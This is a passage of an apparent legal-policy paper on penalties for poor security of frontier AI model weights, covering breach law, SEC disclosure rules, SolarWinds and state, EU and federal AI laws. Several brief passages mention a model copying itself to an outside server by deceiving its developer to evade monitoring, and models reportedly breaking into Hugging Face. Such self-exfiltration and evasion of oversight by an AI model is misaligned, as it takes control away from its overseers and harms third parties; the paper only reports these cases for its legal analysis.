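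The argument is most convincing for neglect as plain as Equifax's. It is less useful in close cases, because a company can find the principle that precautions should match risks in fourteen frameworks and still be unsure whether a particular safeguard is worth the cost.

The same is true of weight security. A developer that protected its weights with the password "micros" would fail any version of the standard. But there is much less agreement about defenses against states and insiders. RAND's experts disagreed about caps on outgoing data, and Anthropic's ASL-3 covers fewer insiders than RAND's SL3. For now, courts could use a duty of reasonable security to punish gross neglect, but the duty would give developers little guidance about SL4 or SL5. A court would also have to extend McGeveran's standard to weights, since his frameworks concern personal data.

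### The European burden of proof

Under the GDPR, a company that loses personal data has to prove that its security was appropriate. The leading case, C-340/21, began after hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. In July 2019 the media reported that data on millions of people had appeared online. One of them, whom the court calls VB, sued the agency over the fear that someone might misuse the data (SCL, 2023).

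The EU's highest court held in December 2023 that a breach does not in itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organization must show that it was adequate (*A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements*, 2024). Clifford Chance (2023) adds that an expert's report is neither always necessary nor always sufficient to show this. According to the ICLR law report, national courts must examine the measures themselves, how the organization applied them and how well they worked in practice. M.D. Anderson might have done worse under this test than in the Fifth Circuit, where having an encryption mechanism was enough.

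The Court of Justice of the European Union also accepted that fear of possible misuse can in itself be compensable harm, according to its press release on the case (*Cybercrime*, 2023). In the Elephant case, by contrast, the Fourth Circuit held that emotional distress could not support a claim for damages without an imminent injury.

This is still not strict liability. According to an article on Mondaq, a company is not liable if its measures were appropriate or its failure did not contribute to the breach. Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella, who advised the court, had described the rule as liability for presumed fault. The GDPR also has process-based penalties, since regulators can fine a company for inadequate security before any breach. The maximum fine for violating the regulation's security article is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

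### Applying breach law to stolen weights

California's breach law would do little about a theft of model weights alone, because its definition of personal information covers items such as a name combined with a Social Security number, medical information or a fingerprint. A plaintiff might argue that a model had memorized such details, but most of the danger from stolen weights is unrelated to them. A developer that carelessly lost one million customers' unencrypted identity documents could owe $107 million to $799 million, but it would owe nothing under the same provision, and would not have to notify consumers, if it carelessly lost only the weights of its most dangerous model.

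Adding model weights to the definition would not be enough, because damages per consumer require a list of consumers. A stolen customer database contains that list, but stolen weights may endanger millions of people whom nobody can identify until someone uses the model against them. A statute could instead require the developer to pay the government a fixed penalty for each theft. Basing the penalty on the model's training cost would make it easy to calculate, though training cost doesn't measure how much damage the model could do.

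Private plaintiffs would also struggle to show injury before anyone used the stolen model. They would be in a weaker position than the two Elephant plaintiffs whose numbers only the hackers had, because the thief would hold nothing that belonged to them. In a footnote, the Fourth Circuit raised the possibility that a more drastic injury could count as a substantial risk at a lower probability, but it took no position. Even if courts accepted this, plaintiffs would still have to show that the danger was imminent and affected them personally. A government agency seeking a civil penalty would usually not have to show such an injury.

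A notice duty would also work differently for model weights. Consumer breaches often come to light because thieves use or sell what they took. Wyndham learned of two intrusions through complaints about card charges, and the Elephant plaintiffs' license numbers turned up on the dark web. A state that copies weights for its own use does not reveal the theft in this way. In Case C, where a theft goes unnoticed for a year, a 30-day deadline would start only when the developer discovered the theft. A developer that seldom checked its logs could delay discovery further, so a notice duty for weights needs a process-based duty to monitor for theft.

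The notice should also go to someone who can act on it. A consumer who learns of a stolen card number can cancel the card, but a member of the public can do almost nothing about a stolen model. A government might be able to investigate the thief or warn likely targets, and a confidential report would let it start before the thief knew the theft had been discovered.

The burden of proof would matter most in Case C, because after a year the developer may no longer have records showing how the thief got in. Plaintiffs would lose under California's approach if they could not connect the theft to a lapse, whereas the developer would lose under the European approach if it could not show that its security had been appropriate. The European approach therefore gives the developer a reason to keep records where an intruder cannot delete them. It would be harsher in Case B if a state destroyed the evidence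 of the developer's controls while covering its tracks, because the developer could lose even though those controls were sound.

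## Penalties for concealment and false statements: the SEC cyber rules

A company can also owe a penalty if the government proves that it made a false or misleading statement about its security, or failed to make a required one. In Case A, where a control is missing and nothing happens, the developer owes nothing under this trigger unless it has claimed to have the control. In Case B, where a state steals the weights despite sound controls, it owes nothing if it reports the theft properly. The False Claims Act uses this trigger to protect the government as a customer, and securities law uses it to protect investors. The main enforcer of securities law is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US companies with publicly traded shares.

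### The 2023 rules

In July 2023 the SEC (2023) adopted two disclosure duties for public companies. Under one, a company that decides a cybersecurity incident is material must describe it within four business days under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. Companies use this form to tell investors about important events between regular reports. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies* explains that the filing covers the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company.

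The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that someone has copied its weights, and takes three weeks to work out which model the thief has. If it decides on Monday, March 22, that the theft is material, it must file by Friday, March 26. The rule requires the company to make that decision "without unreasonable delay" but sets no number of days.

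A cybersecurity incident is an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardizes the systems or the information on them, according to a summary on JD Supra. This definition suits model weights well. It doesn't specify who must cause the occurrence, so it could cover an engineer who copies weights without permission or a model that copies itself to an outside server. It also covers an intruder who reaches the weights but fails to get them out.

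The filing is public, so a thief may learn from it that the company has discovered the theft. The US Attorney General can therefore delay the filing for up to 120 days, in stages, if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security. AT&T received delays in 2024 after hackers copied its customers' call and text records.

Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of required disclosures, sets out the other duty. Each year, a company must describe its processes, "if any", for managing cybersecurity risks, along with the roles of its board and managers. A company with no such processes could comply by saying so.

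The penalties for filing late or not at all are fairly mild. According to another JD Supra article, a company that files Item 1.05 late can still use Form S-3, a short form for raising money quickly. The SEC also shielded companies from the main kind of securities fraud claim when their only fault is a missed Item 1.05 filing, though it can still penalize them for missing it.

### *SEC v. SolarWinds*

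The leading case arose from events before these rules existed. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Hackers linked to Russia inserted malicious code into its Orion product, and customers installed the code with routine updates. SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown. According to Paul, Weiss, a law firm that filed a brief supporting the defendants, this was the SEC's first case to allege intentional fraud in cybersecurity disclosures.

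Most of the charges concerned SolarWinds' public statements. A "Security Statement" on its website claimed that the company enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access, and the SEC alleged that it did neither. According to the complaint, one password was "solarwinds123". The SEC also alleged that the company's filings presented known risks as generic and hypothetical, and that its first announcement of the attack understated what had happened.

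The SEC also alleged that SolarWinds lacked "internal accounting controls" to protect its source code and networks. In a separate charge, it alleged that employees did not promptly report security problems to the executives responsible for disclosure, according to a release on Publicnow (2024).

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed all of the SEC's claims except the fraud claims over the Security Statement. He found that the company's filings had warned investors clearly enough about the danger of an attack. SolarWinds had announced the compromise two days after learning of it, and he thought the SEC was judging that announcement with hindsight. He dismissed claims over blog posts and press releases because their praise for the company's security was too general for an investor to rely on. The Security Statement was different because it made specific claims about passwords and access.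 The law firm Covington (2024) points out that SolarWinds had published the statement voluntarily, before the incident.

The charge about accounting controls would have mattered most for model weights. Since 1977, federal law has required public companies to maintain internal accounting controls that allow access to assets only as management has authorized. The SEC reasoned that source code is an asset, so a company that fails to keep hackers away from it has inadequate controls. Model weights are also a valuable asset, so on this theory the SEC could have fined a publicly traded developer for guarding them poorly, even if everything it told investors was true. That would have been a process-based penalty, and it would not have required a new law.

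Engelmayer rejected the SEC's theory because the statute concerns accounting. Its controls exist to ensure the "accuracy and completeness of the financial information" in company reports, according to the ruling as quoted by Mondaq. Morrison (2024), in *Cyber*, adds that Engelmayer found support in the statute's history and purpose. Engelmayer was also concerned that if the law covered every method of protecting a valuable asset, the SEC could regulate the padlocks on storage sheds and the background checks on night guards.

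The SEC had used the same theory a month earlier against R.R. Donnelley, a printing and marketing company, which paid about $2.1 million to settle charges over its response to a ransomware attack. Two of the five commissioners dissented. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it makes the theory a poor basis for protecting weights.

The charge about reporting to executives failed for a reason similar to that in the M.D. Anderson decision on encryption. SolarWinds had a system for rating incidents and reporting serious ones to executives, but its staff underrated two incidents. Engelmayer held that these mistakes did not show that the system was deficient. McDermott's *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation* (2024) likewise distinguishes isolated lapses from a failure to invest in reasonable procedures.

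The SEC permanently dropped the case on November 20, 2025, before the remaining claim reached trial, and said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. SolarWinds and Brown paid the agency nothing, and no court decided whether the Security Statement was false. SolarWinds had settled a separate shareholder lawsuit for $26 million in 2022.

### Four companies that played down the intrusion

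The SEC had more success with other companies affected by the same hacking campaign. In October 2024, three months after Engelmayer's ruling, four technology companies agreed to pay just under $7 million in total, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

| Company | Civil penalty | What the SEC found |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | It described cyber risks as hypothetical, though it knew of two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data |
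| Avaya | $1 million | It reported access to a "limited number" of emails, though it knew the hackers had also reached at least 145 shared files |
| Check Point | $995,000 | It knew of the intrusion but described its risks only in generic terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | It did not disclose what kind of code the hackers stole or how many encrypted credentials they accessed |

The SEC only had to compare what each of these companies knew with what the company told investors, and did not have to show that any of them had poor security. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented, arguing that the omitted details were immaterial and that companies would respond by filling their reports with trivial incidents.

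Penalties of this size give a developer very little financial reason to disclose a theft. Suppose a developer discovers a theft and expects the news to cut its market value by $5 billion. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the theft will come out anyway, and it will then lose the same $5 billion and pay a fine. With a $4 million fine, silence has an expected cost of about $1 billion, compared with $5 billion for disclosure. The fine would have to exceed $20 billion before disclosure became cheaper. Investors' lawsuits would narrow the gap, and executives may fear prison more than fines, since a jury convicted Uber's former security chief over a concealed breach.

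### The rules in late 2026

Both 2023 duties appear to remain in force as of early December 2026. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC in March 2025 to drop the cyber rules, and two months later banking associations petitioned it to rescind Item 1.05. The SEC doesn't seem to have proposed either change.

A broader reform could still weaken Item 106. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, invited suggestions for cutting immaterial disclosures from Regulation S-K. One suggestion, listed by Mondaq, is to simplify Item 106 so that it avoids "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". If describing their security does embarrass companies into improving it, that would be the rule's main benefit for the people a stolen model could harm, though investors might see it as an unwelcome side effect.

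In the July speech *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, Atkins (2026) considered a "materiality overlay" that would let companies omit any immaterial information that Regulation S-K requires. A developer could then leave out its Item 106 description if it judged the description immaterial to investors. The overlay would change little about Item 1.05, which already applies only to material incidents.

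The SEC has also proposed lighter disclosure for newly listed companies. According to an article on Mondaq, the fullest requirements would apply only after a company had reported publicly for at least 60 months. The proposal on its own should not release a new company from the cyber rules, because it would extend concessions that small companies already have, and in 2023 the SEC gave small companies extra time to comply with Item 1.05 but did not exempt them.

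### Which developers the rules cover

Until recently, the rules covered frontier AI mainly through large technology companies such as Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, became subject to them when it went public in June 2026. Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26. Anthropic (2026) announced that the statement took effect on November 18, and trading began the next day. Item 1.05 now applies to Anthropic, and its first annual report, probably due in early 2027, will have to include an Item 106 description.

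OpenAI would follow if it completes its own offering. It filed confidentially in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A developer that stays private has neither duty, however dangerous its models are.

Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's offering can also sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that Anthropic knew it was false. But the broadest warnings are hard to prove false. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning would be true whether or not Anthropic required two people to approve access to its weights.

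### Would a theft of weights be material?

The Supreme Court treats information as material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to think it important. Atkins reads this to mean that the information must help investors evaluate their financial returns. The SEC acknowledged in 2023 that damage to a company's reputation, customer relationships or competitiveness can make an incident material, but such damage is also a loss to the company.

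If a thief published the weights of Anthropic's newest model, the theft would almost certainly be material, because other companies could sell access to the same model. A secret theft by an intelligence agency is less clearly material. The earlier worked example put the developer's own loss from a theft at $1 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and the amount it had on hand before the offering as $131 billion, so the loss would be about 6% of the first figure and less than 1% of the second. No fixed percentage determines whether a loss is material, and courts also consider losses that may never happen. A 10% chance that the agency would pass the model to a competitor, costing Anthropic $20 billion, would add $2 billion in expected losses for investors to consider.

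Anthropic would probably have to disclose even the secret theft, since its models are its main product and a reasonable investor would want to know that someone else had a copy. Alphabet or Microsoft could more easily argue that the same loss was immaterial, because most of their revenue comes from other businesses, though the stolen model would be just as dangerous. The theft of an old model that no longer earns much could also be immaterial, even if the model were still useful to a terrorist.

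### Candor and vagueness

The main advantage of this design is that nobody has to decide how much security is enough. A court can find that a developer falsely claimed to cap outgoing data without deciding whether such caps work. The SolarWinds ruling also suggests that the claim doesn't have to appear in a financial filing. A publicly traded developer's frontier AI framework could support a fraud case if it makes specific false claims about existing controls. Promises and goals would be harder to use, because a developer can state a goal honestly and still fail to meet it.

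A developer whose framework describes a control it lacks can either install the control or delete the description, and deleting it costs less. Engelmayer's ruling strengthens the incentive to delete, since it let the case proceed over specific statements about passwords but not over vague praise. Item 106 requires some description of security but no list of controls, so general language about a company's processes can satisfy it. Some vagueness is sensible, because a detailed public account of how a developer guards its weights would help thieves.

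The SolarWinds case could also make employees less candid with one another. The SEC relied heavily on internal messages and presentations in which staff described the company's security as weak. A developer's lawyers might respond by telling engineers to put fewer warnings in writing, which would make security problems harder to fix.

Securities law also does little for people outside the company. In Case D, where someone uses stolen weights to injure people, the SEC could fine the developer for lying to investors, but the money would come from the company those investors own and would not go to the injured. A false-statement rule written for AI, like those in some recent state laws, can protect the public directly. It could require developers to give a regulator detailed, confidential reports on their controls, and penalize false reports according to how dangerous the model is, whatever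 the effect on the share price.

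## What frontier AI laws and bills penalize

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that fine large developers for breaking their own published promises, making false statements, or failing to file certain documents and reports. None of these laws lists the security controls a developer must have or fines a developer because someone stole its weights. The European Union goes further and requires adequate cybersecurity. Federal bills from 2026 would raise the fines, require developers to report any theft of weights, or let the government block dangerous models.

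### SB 1047 and its veto

California nearly adopted a much stricter law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to put reasonable cybersecurity protections in place before training began. The protections would have had to suit the model's risks and take account of sophisticated attackers.

A missing protection alone would seldom have led to a fine. The attorney general could have sought one only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Like negligence, this rule required both a lapse and a bad result, but the result did not have to be an injury. If poor security let someone copy the weights, the state could have argued that the violation had caused a theft of property, even if no one had used the copy yet. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in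 training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, considered the bill a minimum precaution. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by cost and size, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a developer deployed its model in a risky setting. The second objection is weaker when weights are stolen, because the thief then decides how the model is deployed.

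### California's SB 53

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. The text appears in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The legislature found that developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough to protect the public, and it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. It also stated in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it created no duty of care.

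The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The clause covers actions by both insiders and outsiders.

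"Unreleased" probably describes the weights rather than the model. Anthropic has released Claude to customers but not its weights, so the clause should cover those weights. It would not cover weights that anyone can already download, since no one needs to steal them. A developer could still argue that a model is "released" once customers can use it. The legislature could have prevented that argument by writing "nonpublic" instead.

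This is management-based regulation in Coglianese and Lazer's terms. It is stricter than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals because the developer must publish its plan and follow it, but it sets no minimum standard for the plan's quality. A developer must describe how it approaches national and international standards, and could comply by explaining why it has not adopted one. It may also redact details to protect its cybersecurity, but must keep the full text for five years.

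A large developer can owe a civil penalty for four things:

- failing to publish or submit a required document;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

The rule on false statements fills a gap in securities law, since it applies to private companies and covers statements whether or not they matter to investors. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

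SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue. A developer just above the revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2% of its annual revenue for one violation. Anthropic, with $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, took in $1 million about every eight minutes. In the earlier worked example, the law had to add $170 million a year to the value of a security program before the developer would buy it. A $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would add less than 1% of that. The attorney general could try to count each unprotected copy or each day as a separate violation, but SB 53 has no rule for counting violations.

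Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, such as reporting incidents, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

### When a theft becomes an incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The one that covers theft is unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". Under this clause, a developer does not have to report the theft of even its most dangerous model to the state unless it causes death or injury.

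The clause does not cover property damage either, however large. Another clause covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes damage of more than $1 billion, but for cyberattacks and theft that definition requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. The developer might therefore have nothing to report if criminals stole a model and directed it themselves to take $5 billion from bank accounts.

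The same statute defines "critical safety incident" more broadly in its chapter on whistleblowers, where the term also covers a theft of weights that damages property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects when they report problems, but it does not affect what the developer has to report.

A model that copies itself to an outside server is a partial exception. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, provided the model deceived the developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A human spy who uses deception to copy the model to an outside server does not trigger this clause.

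### The four cases under SB 53

The next table applies SB 53 to the four invented cases. It assumes that the developer is large and has made no false statements.

| Case | Must the developer report it? | Can California fine the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| **A:** A control is missing and nothing happens | No | Yes, up to $1 million, if its framework promised the control |
| **B:** Controls are sound and a state steals the weights | No | No |
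| **C:** A control is missing and a theft goes unnoticed for a year | No | Yes, up to $1 million, if its framework promised the control |
| **D:** Someone uses stolen weights to injure people | Yes, within 15 days of discovering the incident | Only if it broke its framework or failed to report |

In Case A, the result depends on what the developer wrote in its framework. If it promised two-person approval for all access to weights, leaving one server unprotected is a violation. If it promised only "strong access controls", it can argue that it had them. The state also has to learn of the gap, and SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections or audits. An employee could report it and would be protected from retaliation but, unlike a whistleblower under the False Claims Act, would not receive a share of the fine.

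The answer in Case B could change if the developer's framework promised a result, such as that its weights were secure against state intelligence agencies. If such an agency then stole the weights, the theft would be evidence that the developer had not complied with its framework, even if it had installed every safeguard it knew of. The process-based penalty would then work much like a compromise penalty, so a careful lawyer would advise the developer to promise safeguards instead.

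In Case C, the developer does not have to report the theft under SB 53, even after discovering it, although a publicly traded company might have to tell investors. The government could therefore lose a year in which to trace the thief, and then more time because the developer kept quiet.

The developer must report the theft only in Case D, when the report comes too late to warn the first victims. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the thief would not necessarily learn of them. But the developer may never discover that the model used in an attack was a copy of its own, and then it can't report the theft. A developer that reports on time and has followed its framework owes no penalty, however many people the thief injured.

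### How New York narrowed the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It counted the theft or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them, as a safety incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been injured. In Case B, a developer would have had to report a state's theft of a dangerous model within 72 hours. Fines were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The act also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

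Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments, adopted in 2026, replaced most of the text with language from SB 53. They removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, and a theft of weights now counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The maximum fines fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, but the deadline applies to the same few incidents. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

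Hochul presented the changes as a way to create a common standard with California, and developers benefit from preparing one set of documents. But a common definition of an incident could have required reports of thefts in both states, and the lower fines did not make the paperwork more uniform.

### Audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted in 2026, copies much of SB 53 word for word, including the clauses on unreleased weights and on thefts that cause death or injury. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework can owe up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The $3 million maximum is 0.6% of the $500 million revenue threshold. Only the attorney general can sue under the act.

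Illinois also requires an annual audit. From January 2028, when the duty to have a framework begins, a large developer must hire an independent auditor that has no financial interest in the developer and whose fee does not depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the act's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state.

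The audit makes a fine much more likely in Case A, because an auditor who asks to see how two-person approval works may find the server that lacks it before a thief does. However, under the act the auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises, not whether those promises would prevent a theft, so a developer with a modest framework could pass every year.

Developers also pay fees that cover the cost of administering the act, so the system should not run out of money as the HIPAA audits did. The act's only daily fine is $1,000, or $365,000 for a full year, for failing to file a disclosure statement with information such as the company's address and owners, or failing to correct false information in it.

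In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer cannot wait until it is certain, but the period does not start until the developer has reason to believe that the theft led to an injury.

### Adequate security in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission has had the power to enforce this duty since August 2026. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently violates the duty up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

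This is a process-based penalty with a broad standard. In Case A, the Commission could fine a developer for inadequate security even if the developer had never promised the missing control. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. Even a one-in-eight chance of that fine would justify the $250 million security program in the worked example, though the Commission would probably reserve the maximum for the worst violations.

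A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 explains one way to comply. Signatories must state which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop, and adopt measures to match. The listed measures include encrypting weights, keeping a register of every device that stores them, and reviewing who has access. The register would help with the stray copy that RAND warned about, which an access rule on the main servers would not cover. A model is exempt if the public can already download a more capable one, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

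The code also requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights. In Case B, a developer that had signed the code would have to report the theft to the Commission even though nobody had been hurt and its controls were sound. SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft to California.

EU law does less for the victims in Case D. A fine would not compensate them, and the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, so they would mostly depend on national tort law.

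### The FRONTIER Act

The US Congress has passed no comparable law. In December 2024 a group of senators led by Mitt Romney introduced S. 5616, which would have set up a federal office to review the most powerful models before deployment and required developers to meet cybersecurity standards. It would also have declared Congress's view that the federal government should address extreme risks without shutting out new companies. The bill expired a few weeks later. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Trump administration then focused on removing regulations it considered burdensome, while states continued to pass AI laws.

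In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill to replace the state rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses SB 53's structure but changes the parts that matter most for weight security:

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the framework must cover | "Unreleased" | "Nonpublic" |
| Minimum content of the framework | List of subjects | List of subjects, plus federal minimum requirements |
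| When a theft of weights must be reported | After death or bodily injury | Always |
| Deadline for the report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | Annual |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. These include the theft of weights and loss of control of a model. OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face under the loss-of-control clause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares state laws with an earlier draft of the bill, which also defined incidents without requiring actual harm.

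Under the daily fine, a developer that ignored its own framework for a year could owe $365 million for a single violation, the same amount as in the worked example. In that example, a 50% chance of detection was enough to make the security program worth buying, and an annual audit might well provide that chance. The fine could even be excessive for a company with low revenue, because the bill counts a developer as large if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, even if its revenue in that time was only slightly above $50 million.

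How much the bill would require in Case A depends on the federal minimum requirements, which a new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write. They would have to address the security of nonpublic weights, but they might require every framework to include two-person approval or only to discuss access controls. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow", which suggests that developers would challenge detailed requirements.

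The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organization to judge at least every six months whether their protections were adequate. Unlike the Illinois audit, this review would examine the quality of the framework as well as compliance with it. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could pass that test with weak security, even if a cheap control would make it much safer.

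The secretary of commerce could also suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and violating such an order would cost up to $10 million a day. Because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, the secretary might be able to halt a training run at a developer whose weights were badly exposed, though this would not affect copies that had already been stolen.

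The bill's clause on false statements is weaker than SB 53's. It covers only statements that a developer knows are inaccurate and that appear in the transparency report accompanying a new model. A false claim on a company's website about its access controls could violate SB 53 but not this clause.

The sponsors wanted one national standard. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) argues that this would prevent a patchwork of state rules, and *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) quotes Obernolte on keeping pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". The original bill would have barred states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. This would have done little to weaken the security of model weights,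 because the bill's own rules on theft were stronger, but it would have prevented states from going further later. Generally applicable laws, presumably including negligence law, would have still applied.

### Bills that would block dangerous models

Congress had three major proposals by December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

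Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on outside verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, its former Republican co-leader, has not yet formally joined the new version.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. This would give the regulator strong control over the model's use but little over theft, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends. To protect the weights, the regulator would have to impose security conditions before or during training.

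The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors released a draft on December 2 according to Targeted News Service, would apply earlier. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the bill would also introduce civil penalties. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor, wants "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. Her Democratic co-sponsor Sara Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself and describes the bill as a floor for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticize its timetable. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and a developer could train and lose several models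 in that time.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft in Congress. New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson told AFP the draft would require developers to "maintain a robust security program". That phrase is about as vague as "reasonable cybersecurity".

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The government could not block a model over poorly guarded weights unless it could connect them to one of these dangers.

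Anthropic called the draft a set of sensible policies that it had advocated since June. Safety advocates objected that the draft was too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. The draft would also override some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise it.

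The next table compares all of these laws and bills by what leads to a penalty or another sanction.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Broken framework, false statement, missing document or report | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
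| Illinois act | Enacted; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Same as SB 53, plus a missed audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | In force | Inadequate cybersecurity; missed incident report | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Violation that causes harm or theft, or an imminent threat | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
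| S. 5616 | Expired | Failure to meet federal safeguards | Federal control over deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Since revised | Broken framework, missed report or audit | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | Dangerous model | Government can block the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Missed federal standard; model's unintended actions against others | Civil penalties, blocked release, liability |
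| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Release without approval | Government can withhold approval |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Imminent risk of mass harm | Government can block the model |

### Harm done with stolen weights

The SAFE AI Act draft is the only bill in the table with a new liability rule for harm to outsiders. Hashim and colleagues describe it as making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The rule fits the attack on Hugging Face well, since OpenAI did not intend its models to break into another company. It fits Case D less well, because a thief who uses a stolen model to attack a hospital intends the attack. A court would have to decide whether "unintended" refers to the intentions of the developer or of whoever is running the model.

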